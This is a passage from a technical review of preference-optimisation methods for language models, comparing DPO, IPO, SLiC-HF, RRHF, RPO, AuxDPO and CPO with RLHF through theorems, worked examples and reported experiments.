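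They then trained summarisation models and recorded both penalties during training. With a large $\beta$, the two rose together. With a small $\beta$, the policy moved further away and the relationship broke down. Even where the penalties rose together, they saw "an order of magnitude more drastic variations" in the KL divergence, and took this as a sign that it is hard to control indirectly. However, both penalties grew by a factor of 100 over the ranges they give, the offline penalty from about $10^{-1.5}$ to $10^{0.5}$ and the KL divergence from about $10^{-0.5}$ to $10^{1.5}$. The KL divergence was ten times as large, but it grew by the same proportion.

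The expansion also predicts how the best $\beta$ should differ between losses, because the relative strength of the penalty is $\beta$ times $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. This ratio is 1 for the squared and exponential losses and one half for the logistic loss, so the best $\beta$ should be about twice as large for DPO as for IPO, and the same for the exponential loss as for IPO. In the experiments, most losses, including the exponential, did best at about ten times the $\beta$ of the squared losses. Behaviour near zero can't explain this. A likelier cause is behaviour at large margins, where the squared loss reduces the margin while the logistic and exponential losses keep increasing it, though ever more weakly.

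The hinge loss has no quadratic term. Its slope is constant until $\beta\rho_\theta$ reaches the margin at 1, so SLiC with a reference policy has no pull towards that policy before the margin, and the loss stops driving updates once the margin is reached.

For every loss, summary quality first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Researchers had already seen this pattern when RL policies were optimised against a flawed reward model. Training without RL or a separate reward model evidently does not prevent it. For DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ easily led to a large divergence and poor summaries, while $\beta = 100$ kept the policy too close to its starting point to improve much.

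### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak for offline data, and proposed to add a chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared probability ratio over the reference policy:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1.$$

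For the policy that gives 1% to a one-in-a-million response, this is about 100, while the KL divergence is 0.08.

The change to DPO is small. With $\beta$ times the KL divergence plus $\beta/2$ times the chi-squared divergence as the penalty, the optimal policy satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + c(x).$$

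The term $c(x)$ cancels in a comparison, as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did before. The new loss is the DPO loss with the bracketed expression in place of the log-ratio.

Suppose that a nonsense response has a reference probability of one in a million, and that errors in the data make its fitted reward 2 higher than that of every other response. With $\beta = 0.1$ and only the KL penalty, its weight relative to the other responses grows by a factor of $e^{20}$, and the optimal policy produces it 99.8% of the time. With the chi-squared term added, it is only about 18 times as likely as under the reference policy, or about one in 55,000 responses.

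Huang and colleagues proved that the expected reward of their policy falls short of a target policy's by at most the order of $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ measures how well the data cover that target policy alone. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a policy class that contains the optimum, and bounded true and implicit rewards. The constant factor in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the true rewards, but only polynomially with the limit on the implicit ones. So an offline loss with no RL and no fresh samples can have a guarantee under partial coverage, but it can't compete with a policy whose responses the data leave out.

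### A fine-tuning loss as a form of pessimism

Liu, Lu and colleagues reached a similar guarantee with a term that SLiC-HF and RRHF already had in some form. They began with a pessimistic version of RLHF:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + L(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $y$ comes from the policy $\pi$, $y'$ comes from a fixed baseline policy, and $L(r)$ is the usual reward model loss. An imaginary adversary picks the reward that makes the policy look worst relative to the baseline, but it must keep $L(r)$ low, so it can only exploit uncertainty about the reward that the data don't resolve. The weight $\eta$ sets how pessimistic the method is.

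This looks hard to compute, but it simplifies in three steps:

1. If the class of rewards is convex, or nearly so in a technical sense, the maximum and the minimum can change places without affecting the answer.
2. For a given reward, the best policy is now the familiar $\pi^*$, and the reward minus the KL penalty equals $\beta\log Z$. The pessimistic term is therefore $\eta$ times $\beta\log Z - r(x,y')$, averaged over baseline responses.
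3. By the formula for the implicit reward, this is $-\eta\beta\log(\pi^*(y' \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x))$. The reference policy is fixed, so only $-\eta\beta\log\pi^*(y' \mid x)$ matters.

The last expression is a supervised fine-tuning loss on baseline responses. Adding it to the DPO loss gives the full loss for regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

For example, when the data compare only A and B, many policies minimise the DPO loss, and adding a small fine-tuning term selects one of them. If the baseline consists of the preferred responses, the selected policy is close to (0.38, 0.62, 0), which scores 1.27 on the RLHF objective. If the baseline is the reference policy, the selected policy is close to (0.30, 0.50, 0.20), which scores 1.20. In both cases, the policy that answers C 90% of the time is no longer a solution.

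The guarantee assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the class of rewards contains the true one, and that all rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Given $N$ comparisons, the policy's expected true reward then falls short of any competing policy's by at most the order of

$$\frac{e^{2R}\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The coverage constant $C$ measures errors in reward differences between the competing policy $\pi$ and the baseline, relative to errors on the data. The factor $\iota$ grows slowly with the size of the reward class. By the exact formula, bringing the shortfall below 0.1 takes about 3 million comparisons when rewards lie between 0 and 2, $C = 1$, and $\iota = 2$. The formula is useful for identifying which quantities matter, but not for deciding how many labels to buy.

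Liu, Lu and colleagues tested RPO on two language models of about 7 billion parameters, using the preferred responses as the baseline. GPT-4 chose RPO's responses over DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other, but each test had only 150 examples, so these differences could be chance. RPO also did slightly better on two chat benchmarks. The clearest result was that RPO kept the probability of preferred responses much higher during training than DPO did, as the extra term should.

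RPO does not prevent overconfidence about responses in the data. The paper's example has three responses and one comparison, which the best response won. DPO's loss allows any split of probability between the winner and the response nobody judged, while RPO always selects the winner. That is correct here, but if the labeller had made a mistake, RPO would have selected the worse response just as firmly.

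### Does the proof reach SLiC and RRHF?

The proof is for the logistic loss with a reference policy, so it does not apply to SLiC-HF or RRHF as published. Part of it still applies to SLiC-HF, because the three steps above use only the convexity of $L(r)$, and the hinge loss is convex. If the reference policy is uniform, as in Mao and colleagues' derivation from entropy, and $\beta = 1$, the steps give exactly SLiC-HF's loss, with $\eta$ as the weight $\lambda$ on the supervised term. One can therefore regard SLiC-HF's fine-tuning term as pessimism about a reward model trained with a hinge loss.

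The statistical part of the argument does not carry over. Liu, Lu and colleagues rely on the fact that a reward function with a nearly optimal logistic loss must predict reward differences well on the data. The hinge loss recovers at best the order of two responses, so one can infer little from a low value about how much their rewards differ. The uniform reference policy also reintroduces the problem of nonsense responses.

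The baseline also matters because the data have to cover it. SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank variant can use the best of the model's own samples, which come from the same source as the pairs. The direct variant used human-written summaries with pairs from other models, so its coverage may well have been worse. The theorem sets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the weight on the fine-tuning term shrinks as data accumulate, while SLiC-HF uses a fixed $\lambda$.

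Even the algebra fails for RRHF, because it divides its scores by length, so they are not the implicit rewards of any objective with an ordinary KL or entropy term. Its supervised term on the best response resembles RPO's and plausibly has a similar effect. The earlier calculation, in which the policy imitates the best of several samples, still better explains why RRHF stays near the reference policy.

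### An analysis that includes SLiC-HF's own loss

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov set aside the derivation from the RLHF objective. They treat each method as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{b(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{b(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $b$ is a base policy that need not be a probability distribution. DPO and IPO use the reference policy as $b$. SLiC-HF has $b = 1$ and a hinge loss, so this framework includes its ranking term without the changes that Tang and colleagues made. RRHF isn't in it, and the published version explains that there is no straightforward way to include division by length.

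Agarwal and colleagues treat SLiC-HF's supervised term as restricting training to policies with low enough cross-entropy on some sensible target texts. They treat early stopping the same way. This is convenient, but any guarantee then assumes that the policy they hope to find is among those allowed. In effect, the supervised term helps if a good policy has low cross-entropy on the target texts.

The benchmark is a policy $\pi^*$ with the lowest possible loss on every pair at once, chosen because earlier work had shown that offline losses of this kind can't reach the Nash equilibrium in general. For DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences, $\pi^*$ is the RLHF optimum. With $b = 1$ and the logistic loss, it is the policy proportional to $e^{r}$.

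Their theorem needs five conditions:

- **Bounded probabilities.** The log-probability of every response is at most $R/4$ in size, for every policy considered.
- **Realisability.** The class of policies contains a policy with the best margin on every pair.
- **A proper loss.** The best margin for a pair depends only on the proportion of people who prefer each response.
- **Coverage.** When a policy's log-probabilities differ from those of $\pi^*$, after centring on the data average, the mean squared difference on responses from $\pi^*$ is at most $C$ times that on the data.
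- **Curvature.** The average loss rises by at least $c/2$ times the squared error as margins move away from those of $\pi^*$.

If a policy's average loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)\big] \le \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^R}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c}.$$

In the proof, curvature ensures that a small excess loss implies small errors in the margins on the data, coverage extends this to the responses of $\pi^*$, and the bound on probabilities then implies a small KL divergence. The excess loss typically falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so its square root falls only like $n^{-1/4}$, and halving that square root takes 16 times as much data.

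The theorem's bound is most favourable for the squared loss, whose curvature is the same everywhere. The logistic loss flattens as margins grow, and its $c$ falls exponentially with $R$. The squared hinge loss has curvature only up to its margin. Agarwal and colleagues give no value of $c$ for SLiC's plain hinge loss.

Curvature may not be the main obstacle for SLiC-HF. When 73% of labellers prefer one response, the average hinge loss rises by 0.46 per unit below the margin and by 0.27 per unit above it. This sharp minimum meets the curvature condition as long as margins are bounded. The condition fails when labellers are unanimous, because the loss is then flat above the margin.

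Realisability is harder to satisfy. In the running example, SLiC-HF's best log-probability gap is 1 for every pair. But if the first response leads the second by 1 and the second leads the third by 1, the first must lead the third by 2, so no policy has the best gap on all three pairs. The theorem therefore does not apply to SLiC-HF when a prompt has three or more responses that people rank strictly.

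The published version of the paper adds a theorem for approximate realisability, in which the loss of $\pi^*$ on each pair may be slightly above the best possible. But this theorem requires the loss function to be strongly convex, and a hinge made of two straight lines is not. More data wouldn't help, since the excess loss on the pair B and C stays at about 0.12 however many labels there are. SLiC-HF's original loss therefore fits the framework, but the theorem gives it no guarantee except in special cases.

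### What the experiments found

Agarwal and colleagues tested the theory on TL;DR summaries with a 770-million-parameter model. They combined the logistic and squared losses with the two base policies and trained each version for 20,000 steps of 32 pairs. They used Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large language model, to compare the trained models' summaries with the starting model's. The table gives the average margin in the last batch, which they used to estimate $R$, and the curvature at that margin.

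| Loss | Base policy | Average margin | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Reference policy (DPO) | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | Uniform | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared | Reference policy (IPO) | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | Uniform | 4.9 | 2.0 |

Both logistic versions improved for about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. The squared versions improved about as fast and stayed good. With the squared loss, the reference policy was consistently better than the uniform base. With the logistic loss, it was slightly worse early on and better after about 5,000 steps, by which time both policies were bad.

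The pattern fits the theory, and the true contrast in curvature is larger than the table suggests. The listed values match the curvature with respect to $\beta$ times the margin, but the theorem requires the curvature with respect to the margin itself. Converting them means multiplying by $\beta^2$. Since $\beta$ was 0.1 for the logistic loss and 0.5 for the squared loss, this divides the first two figures by 100 and the last two by 4.

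However, the theorem does not explain the results quantitatively. With $R = 73$, the factor $e^R/2$ is about $10^{31}$, so the bound is useless for DPO well before the collapse. The bound is hardly better for IPO, because the estimate of 4.7 is an average margin, while the first condition limits the log-probabilities of whole responses. If a 24-token summary has a log-probability of −1 per token, $R$ must be at least 96.

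A simpler explanation also fits. Each pair has one label, so the logistic loss has no minimum at a finite margin, and the margin keeps growing as long as training continues. The peak at 2,000 steps came after 64,000 pairs, about one pass through a data set the size of SLiC-HF's. A developer who stopped there might have lost little by choosing DPO, which would be consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that different losses reach similar peaks.

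The experiments also did not test SLiC-HF itself, since none of them used a hinge loss. The closest evidence is the comparison of base policies, which suggests that omitting the reference policy does some harm. According to the training details, all runs used a weak KL penalty, so even the versions with a uniform base had some connection to the reference policy. The judge's instructions also specified very short summaries, which may have counted against any method that writes longer ones.

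### Fresh comparisons and greedy policies

Developers can fill gaps in the data by collecting more comparisons as the policy changes. Xiong and colleagues analysed such an iterative procedure along with their offline bounds. Each round uses one policy trained for high reward and a second chosen to produce responses whose rewards are most uncertain relative to the first's, so that new labels are collected where they are most informative. Finding the second policy is difficult for a language model, as is applying pessimism in the offline case.

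Wu, Yang and colleagues proved that neither optimism nor pessimism is necessary when the objective has a KL penalty. Their offline algorithm fits a preference model by maximum likelihood and returns the optimal policy for that model, without correcting for uncertainty. The online version repeats both steps after every label. For each comparison, it draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy.

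The proof relies on the fact that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy keeps each response's probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its probability under the reference policy. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every candidate for the optimum. If both responses in each pair are samples from the reference policy, the coverage constant is 1. This favours SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank variant over the direct variant, whose pairs came from other models.

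The KL penalty also limits the harm from small reward errors. In the running example, raising A's reward by 0.1 lowers the resulting policy's score on the true objective by about 0.0012, and doubling the error to 0.2 quadruples the shortfall to 0.0048. Reward errors shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the shortfall shrinks like $1/n$, and reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many comparisons instead of a hundred times as many. In the online setting, regret grows only like $\log T$. Liu, Lu and colleagues' slower rate is not directly comparable, because they measure expected reward without the penalty.

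The results hold for both Bradley-Terry and general preferences. For general preferences, the target is the Nash equilibrium with a KL penalty. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested the online version in simulations with six possible responses. Greedy sampling did about as well as methods that explore deliberately, though its regret became slightly higher as the rounds accumulated.

This theorem is closer to ordinary RLHF than the theorems for pessimistic algorithms are, because it describes the usual two steps with an exact optimum in place of PPO. It also applies to a version of DPO that searches only over the optimal policies of the candidate rewards. The DPO loss of each such policy equals the reward model loss of its reward, so this RL-free search gives the same result as fitting the reward first, and has the same guarantee under the theorem's assumptions.

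The DPO version must keep rewards within the bound, however, and an ordinary network doesn't do this. If the data compare only A and B, limiting reward gaps to 2 would keep C's probability at or below 0.53, but an unrestricted policy can bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem relies on maximum likelihood, so it doesn't cover SLiC or RRHF.

For Bradley-Terry preferences, the number of comparisons that guarantees a shortfall of at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

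$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\cdot\frac{C\,\log(N_R/\delta)}{\epsilon},$$

where $N_R$ is the number of reward functions under consideration. The factor in front is about 120 when $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, Rafailov and colleagues' default for DPO, it is about 79 billion, while InstructGPT's comparison data covered 33,000 prompts.

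## Limited models and gradient training

The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum assumes that the policy can be any distribution and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. A language model has far more possible responses than weights, so it can't set each probability independently. An update on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses outside the pair. A direct method can therefore produce a worse policy than RLHF even when the comparisons are unlimited and follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

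### When the best policy is out of reach

If the policy family excludes the RLHF optimum, DPO returns the member that best predicts the comparisons. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what "best" means here. With unlimited labels, the DPO loss is, up to a constant,

$$\sum_{y,y'} n(y,y')\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y') \,\|\, p_\theta(y \succ y')\big),$$

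where $n(y,y')$ is the number of comparisons of that pair, $p^*$ is the true preference probability and $p_\theta$ is the one that the policy's implicit rewards predict. In geometric terms, the implicit rewards that the family can express form a surface, and DPO chooses the point on it closest to the true reward. The pair counts determine how much each error adds to the distance. If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it whatever the counts are. If not, a different mix of pairs gives a different policy.

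Their main example has three responses with the same reward gaps as the running example, so the rewards of A, B and C can again be 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy now gives each a probability of one third. The policy family has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. A's implicit reward is $\beta\theta$ above C's and B's is $\beta\theta$ below C's, although both should be above C's. The table gives the results for $\beta = 1$, calculated from the formulas.

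| Policy | A, B, C | Average reward | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A and C | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A and B | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs B and C | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| RLHF optimum within the family | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

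When nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO fits the 73% majority for A by setting $\theta = 1$. This makes B, the best response, the least likely of the three, and the average reward falls below the reference policy's. RLHF with an accurate reward can't lower the average reward if its RL stage finds the optimum. The reference policy is always an option and has no KL penalty, so the optimum's average reward must be at least as high.

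SLiC-HF's ranking term has the same fault. Its best log-probability gap between A and C is also 1, so it leads to the same policy as DPO on the same data.

The failure requires a lopsided data set. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction only when comparisons of A and C make up more than about 65% of the data. Gopalan and colleagues state that both responses in a pair are samples from the reference policy. In this example, that would make all three pairs equally common, and DPO would come close to the RLHF optimum. The example therefore proves that DPO has no general guarantee in a restricted family, even when the data cover every response, but it doesn't show that ordinary sampling causes this failure. However, public data sets often mix responses from several models, so their pair frequencies may be far from what the reference policy would produce.

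### The AuxDPO repair

In a restricted family, many different reward functions have the same best policy. Gopalan and colleagues showed that, when $\beta$ is large, adding a function $\delta(y)$ to the reward leaves the RLHF optimum unchanged if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] = 0.$$

AuxDPO adds an adjustable number $\delta(y)$ to each response's implicit reward and trains these numbers together with the policy, subject to this constraint. The numbers account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express.

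In the example, the constraint requires A and B to have the same $\delta$. With $\beta = 1$, setting $\theta = -0.5$ and the shared $\delta$ 1.5 above C's matches all three true reward gaps exactly, so the solution is the same for every mix of pairs. It scores 1.12 on the RLHF objective, slightly below the family's maximum of 1.15, because the constraint is accurate only for large $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, AuxDPO's $\theta$ is within about 5% of the RLHF optimum. DPO's default $\beta$ of 0.1 is far from the conditions of the proof.

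The version for large language models also departs from the theory, which assumes more responses than weights, so that many nonzero choices of $\delta$ satisfy the constraint. In practice, there are two values of $\delta$ per training pair and usually far more weights than pairs. The gradients in the constraint are then normally linearly independent, so the only exact solution sets every $\delta$ to zero, which is ordinary DPO. Gopalan and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty on each batch and keep the $\delta$ values away from zero by normalising them or imposing a floor. The experiments with full fine-tuning therefore test a looser method than the one in the theorem.

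AuxDPO still performed well in tests. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with ten options each, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25.4% correctly before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it reached 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. In a separate test of whether models gave the better answer a higher probability, AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. It also had a clear lead when only the last block of the network or a small adapter was trainable, as one would expect if limited capacity were the problem. But none of the experiments included RLHF, so they don't show that AuxDPO gets closer to RLHF's policy, which is what it was designed to do.

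### Which method suffers more from a small model

RLHF uses a reward model and a policy model, and either can be too small. Shi and colleagues compared the methods in each case, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They scored the resulting policies on the RLHF objective with the true reward.

| Reward family contains the true reward | Policy family contains the RLHF optimum | Better method |
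|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Either one |

In the second row, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available, while DPO may not find that policy. Online DPO, which collects fresh comparisons during training, doesn't always do better. Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which it ends with the same inferior policy, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's. In the third row, RLHF optimises a wrong reward, while DPO can still fit the preferences correctly.

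In one special case of the last row, the two methods tie. This happens when the reward family consists of exactly the implicit rewards that the policy family can express, up to a constant for each prompt. Both methods then fit the same reward to the same comparisons, and the policy family already contains the optimal policy for that reward, so the RL stage can only return that policy. Shi and colleagues credit this result to Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues' *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). Online DPO can beat both methods here, because fresh comparisons may improve the fit where the policy now puts its probability. The tie also holds for other losses if both methods use the same one, as in Tang and colleagues' theorem.

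If the methods tie when the families match, something else must explain why RL often does better in practice. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, Swamy and colleagues proposed that the true reward is often simpler than the policy that optimises it. Learning a simple reward first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

One can see why by looking at how a language model would have to implement the RLHF optimum one token at a time. The optimal probability of the next token $y_t$ is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{q(y_t)/\beta}$. For the last token of a response, $q$ is the reward. For any earlier token,

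$$q(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{q(s)/\beta}\big],$$

where $s$ is the token that follows. A reward model only has to judge the finished text. The policy has to know, at every word, how well the reference policy would be likely to continue from there. A reward that checks whether the final answer is correct may be simple, but the best opening sentence depends on which openings tend to lead to correct answers. This supports the common practice of using a reward model smaller than the policy, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT.

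Shi and colleagues proved a finite-sample version of the argument for two-token responses. The true reward depends on only $k$ of the first token's $d$ features, but the correct DPO policy depends on all $d$ because it must also account for the second token. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity can reduce the squared error in reward differences to the order of $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of the order of $d/n$. If $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

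This advantage depends on the estimator. The faster rate requires a search over all possible sets of $k$ features, which is impractical when $d$ is large. The efficient alternative in the theorem has an error of up to $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, or a million comparisons here. At that sample size, the efficient method's bound is about 0.008 and DPO's error is of the order of 0.001, so the theorem doesn't show that the efficient method is more accurate. Ordinary reward model training doesn't impose sparsity. Shi and colleagues also point out that when both models are linear in the features of whole responses, the two methods need the same number of samples.

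The experiments used GPT-2-large and data on harmless responses, with an existing reward model as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and worse when the reward model was too limited. Reward models trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons also predicted preferences better than DPO policies did, especially with little data. These results agree with the theory, though each comes from one small model and three random seeds.

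Their explanation of an older result is less convincing. They attribute DPO's better performance than PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' film review experiment to a weak reward model. But DPO also beat PPO there when PPO had access to the true reward, so a weak reward model can't be the whole explanation.

### Does the equivalence need a good reference policy?

Yang and colleagues' condition for equivalence, that the RLHF optimum must make every preferred response more probable than the rejected one, can be written as a requirement on the reference policy:

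$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution into Bradley-Terry works without this condition, and say that DPO and RLHF differ in their optima instead. The DPO loss on a recorded pair always falls as the margin grows, so they take DPO's optimal margin to be infinite, whereas they take RLHF's to be finite.

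DPO's infinite margin and RLHF's finite optimum come from different data. DPO's margin is infinite because the labels always favour the same response, and fitting RLHF's reward model to those labels would make its reward gap infinite too. The finite RLHF optimum assumes that the true reward is known.

The earlier example with a poor reference policy showed that the condition isn't necessary for unrestricted policies to have the same optimum, and it isn't sufficient either. Suppose the true reward gap is 1, $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy gives both responses the same probability, so the condition holds. If the data contain only wins for the preferred response, DPO's margin still grows without limit, while the optimum for the true reward has a margin of 1.

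Their argument about slow training is more persuasive. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the preferred response starts with a log-probability 50 lower than the rejected one's, the weight on DPO's gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.007 by the time the two are equally probable, so the policy may never reach that point. But under the Bradley-Terry model, it should do so only if more than 99.3% of people prefer the preferred response. A policy that stops earlier may be optimal under the RLHF objective.

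For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and $\beta = 0.1$, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in their data violated the condition. The exact figure is doubtful because it depends on an average reward gap of only 0.02. If that were a gap in Bradley-Terry reward, people would choose the preferred response only about 50.5% of the time, so the scores were probably on another scale. A larger gap would lower the figure, but many violations would remain because the log-probability differences had a standard deviation of 47. Some of that spread presumably reflects differences in response length.

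Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a margin to DPO's loss so that the preferred response ends up more probable than the rejected one in absolute terms. SLiC-HF and RRHF already aim for an absolute order, because neither has a reference policy in its ranking term, but both scored below DPO on Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark of difficult user requests. The starting model had a win rate of 19.2%, which RRHF raised to 20.5%, SLiC-HF to 22.9%, DPO to 28.9% and CPO to 32.6%. Aiming for an absolute order is evidently not enough to match DPO, although differences in tuning may explain part of the gap.

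CPO had a larger advantage over DPO when Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned the reference policy on rejected responses. Its win rates on another chat benchmark were then 20% to 23%, compared with 15% to 17% for DPO. This is evidence that DPO depends on a reasonable reference policy. It doesn't show that DPO departs from RLHF, because they didn't run RLHF, and its KL penalty would also have held the policy near the damaged reference.

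### How a preferred response can become less likely

Direct losses fall as the gap between two responses grows, and the gap can grow while both become less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a drop in the probability of preferred responses likelihood displacement. Displacement is harmful when the probability goes to something worse. In the original running example, however, the RLHF optimum itself lowers A's probability, because the probability goes to B, which is better.

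Earlier work attributed the preferred response's loss of probability to limited model capacity, multiple training examples or the initial fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by training on a single prompt for which both responses were single tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained probability included "No" and "Never". The preferred token also lost probability when they skipped the initial fine-tuning or replaced DPO with IPO.

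The cause lies in how a language model computes probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $z$ has its own vector $W_z$, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. For a single pair of tokens, Razin and colleagues proved that gradient descent lowers the log-probability of the preferred token faster, or raises it more slowly, the larger this quantity is:

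$$\langle W_{y_w}, W_{y_l}\rangle + \sum_{z \neq y_w, y_l} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle.$$

The first term is large when the two tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large when the unembeddings of other probable tokens point in the direction of the difference between those two unembeddings, and these other tokens gain the most.

This can favour the opposite of the preferred answer. Suppose that only three tokens matter, training changes only $h$, and "No" and "Never" differ along a single direction that represents the strength of a negation. "No" is at 2 along this direction, "Never" at 3 and "Yes" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ towards weaker negation. A gradient step of 1 changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −2, −3 and +2. If their probabilities start at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, they end at 0.07, 0.03 and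 0.90. "No" is now 2.7 times as probable as "Never", but the model nearly always answers "Yes".

Razin and colleagues also proved that if $h$ stayed fixed and only the unembeddings changed, training on a single pair could never lower the preferred token's probability. Displacement therefore depends on the shared representation, which a proof about unrestricted policies leaves out.

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings of all the tokens matter. Razin and colleagues summarised their effect in the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

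$$\Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\; \sum_k h^l_k \Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_k h^w_k\Big\|^2,$$

where $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ are the embeddings from which the model predicts the $k$th token of each response. The derivation treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter and sets some coefficients to 1 because they were mostly positive in real models. The score is therefore a prediction to test, not an exact law.

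Razin and colleagues tested the score by dividing UltraFeedback into groups of 512 pairs with different scores and training a model on each group. The higher the scores, the more the log-probability of preferred responses fell, but in the groups with the lowest scores it rose. Earlier work had suggested the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other as a warning sign, but it was almost no use for predicting these changes.

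The most worrying result came from safety training. Chat models wrote two responses to each unsafe request and were then trained with DPO to prefer refusals. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding a supervised fine-tuning loss also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

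Displacement arises from the path training takes, while the failure in the AuxDPO analysis lies at the minimum of the loss. A better optimiser might avoid displacement, but it would reach that minimum more reliably.

### What changes with SLiC's gradient

The theorem applies to any differentiable, convex loss on the difference in log-probability between two responses, provided the loss falls as the difference grows from its starting value. Razin and colleagues include SLiC's hinge among these losses, with a minor adjustment for the corner at the margin. Unlike much of the theory about SLiC, their analysis doesn't add a reference policy. It omits the supervised term, which they treat separately.

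For a single pair, the gradient of SLiC-HF's full loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,g\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\bar{y} \mid x),$$

where $g$ is 1 while the log-probability gap is below $\delta$ and 0 once it is above. DPO's gradient contains the same difference, multiplied by $\beta\sigma(-\beta\rho_\theta)$, which shrinks but never reaches zero. The ranking terms of the two methods therefore push the model in the same direction on a given pair and differ in how long they do so.

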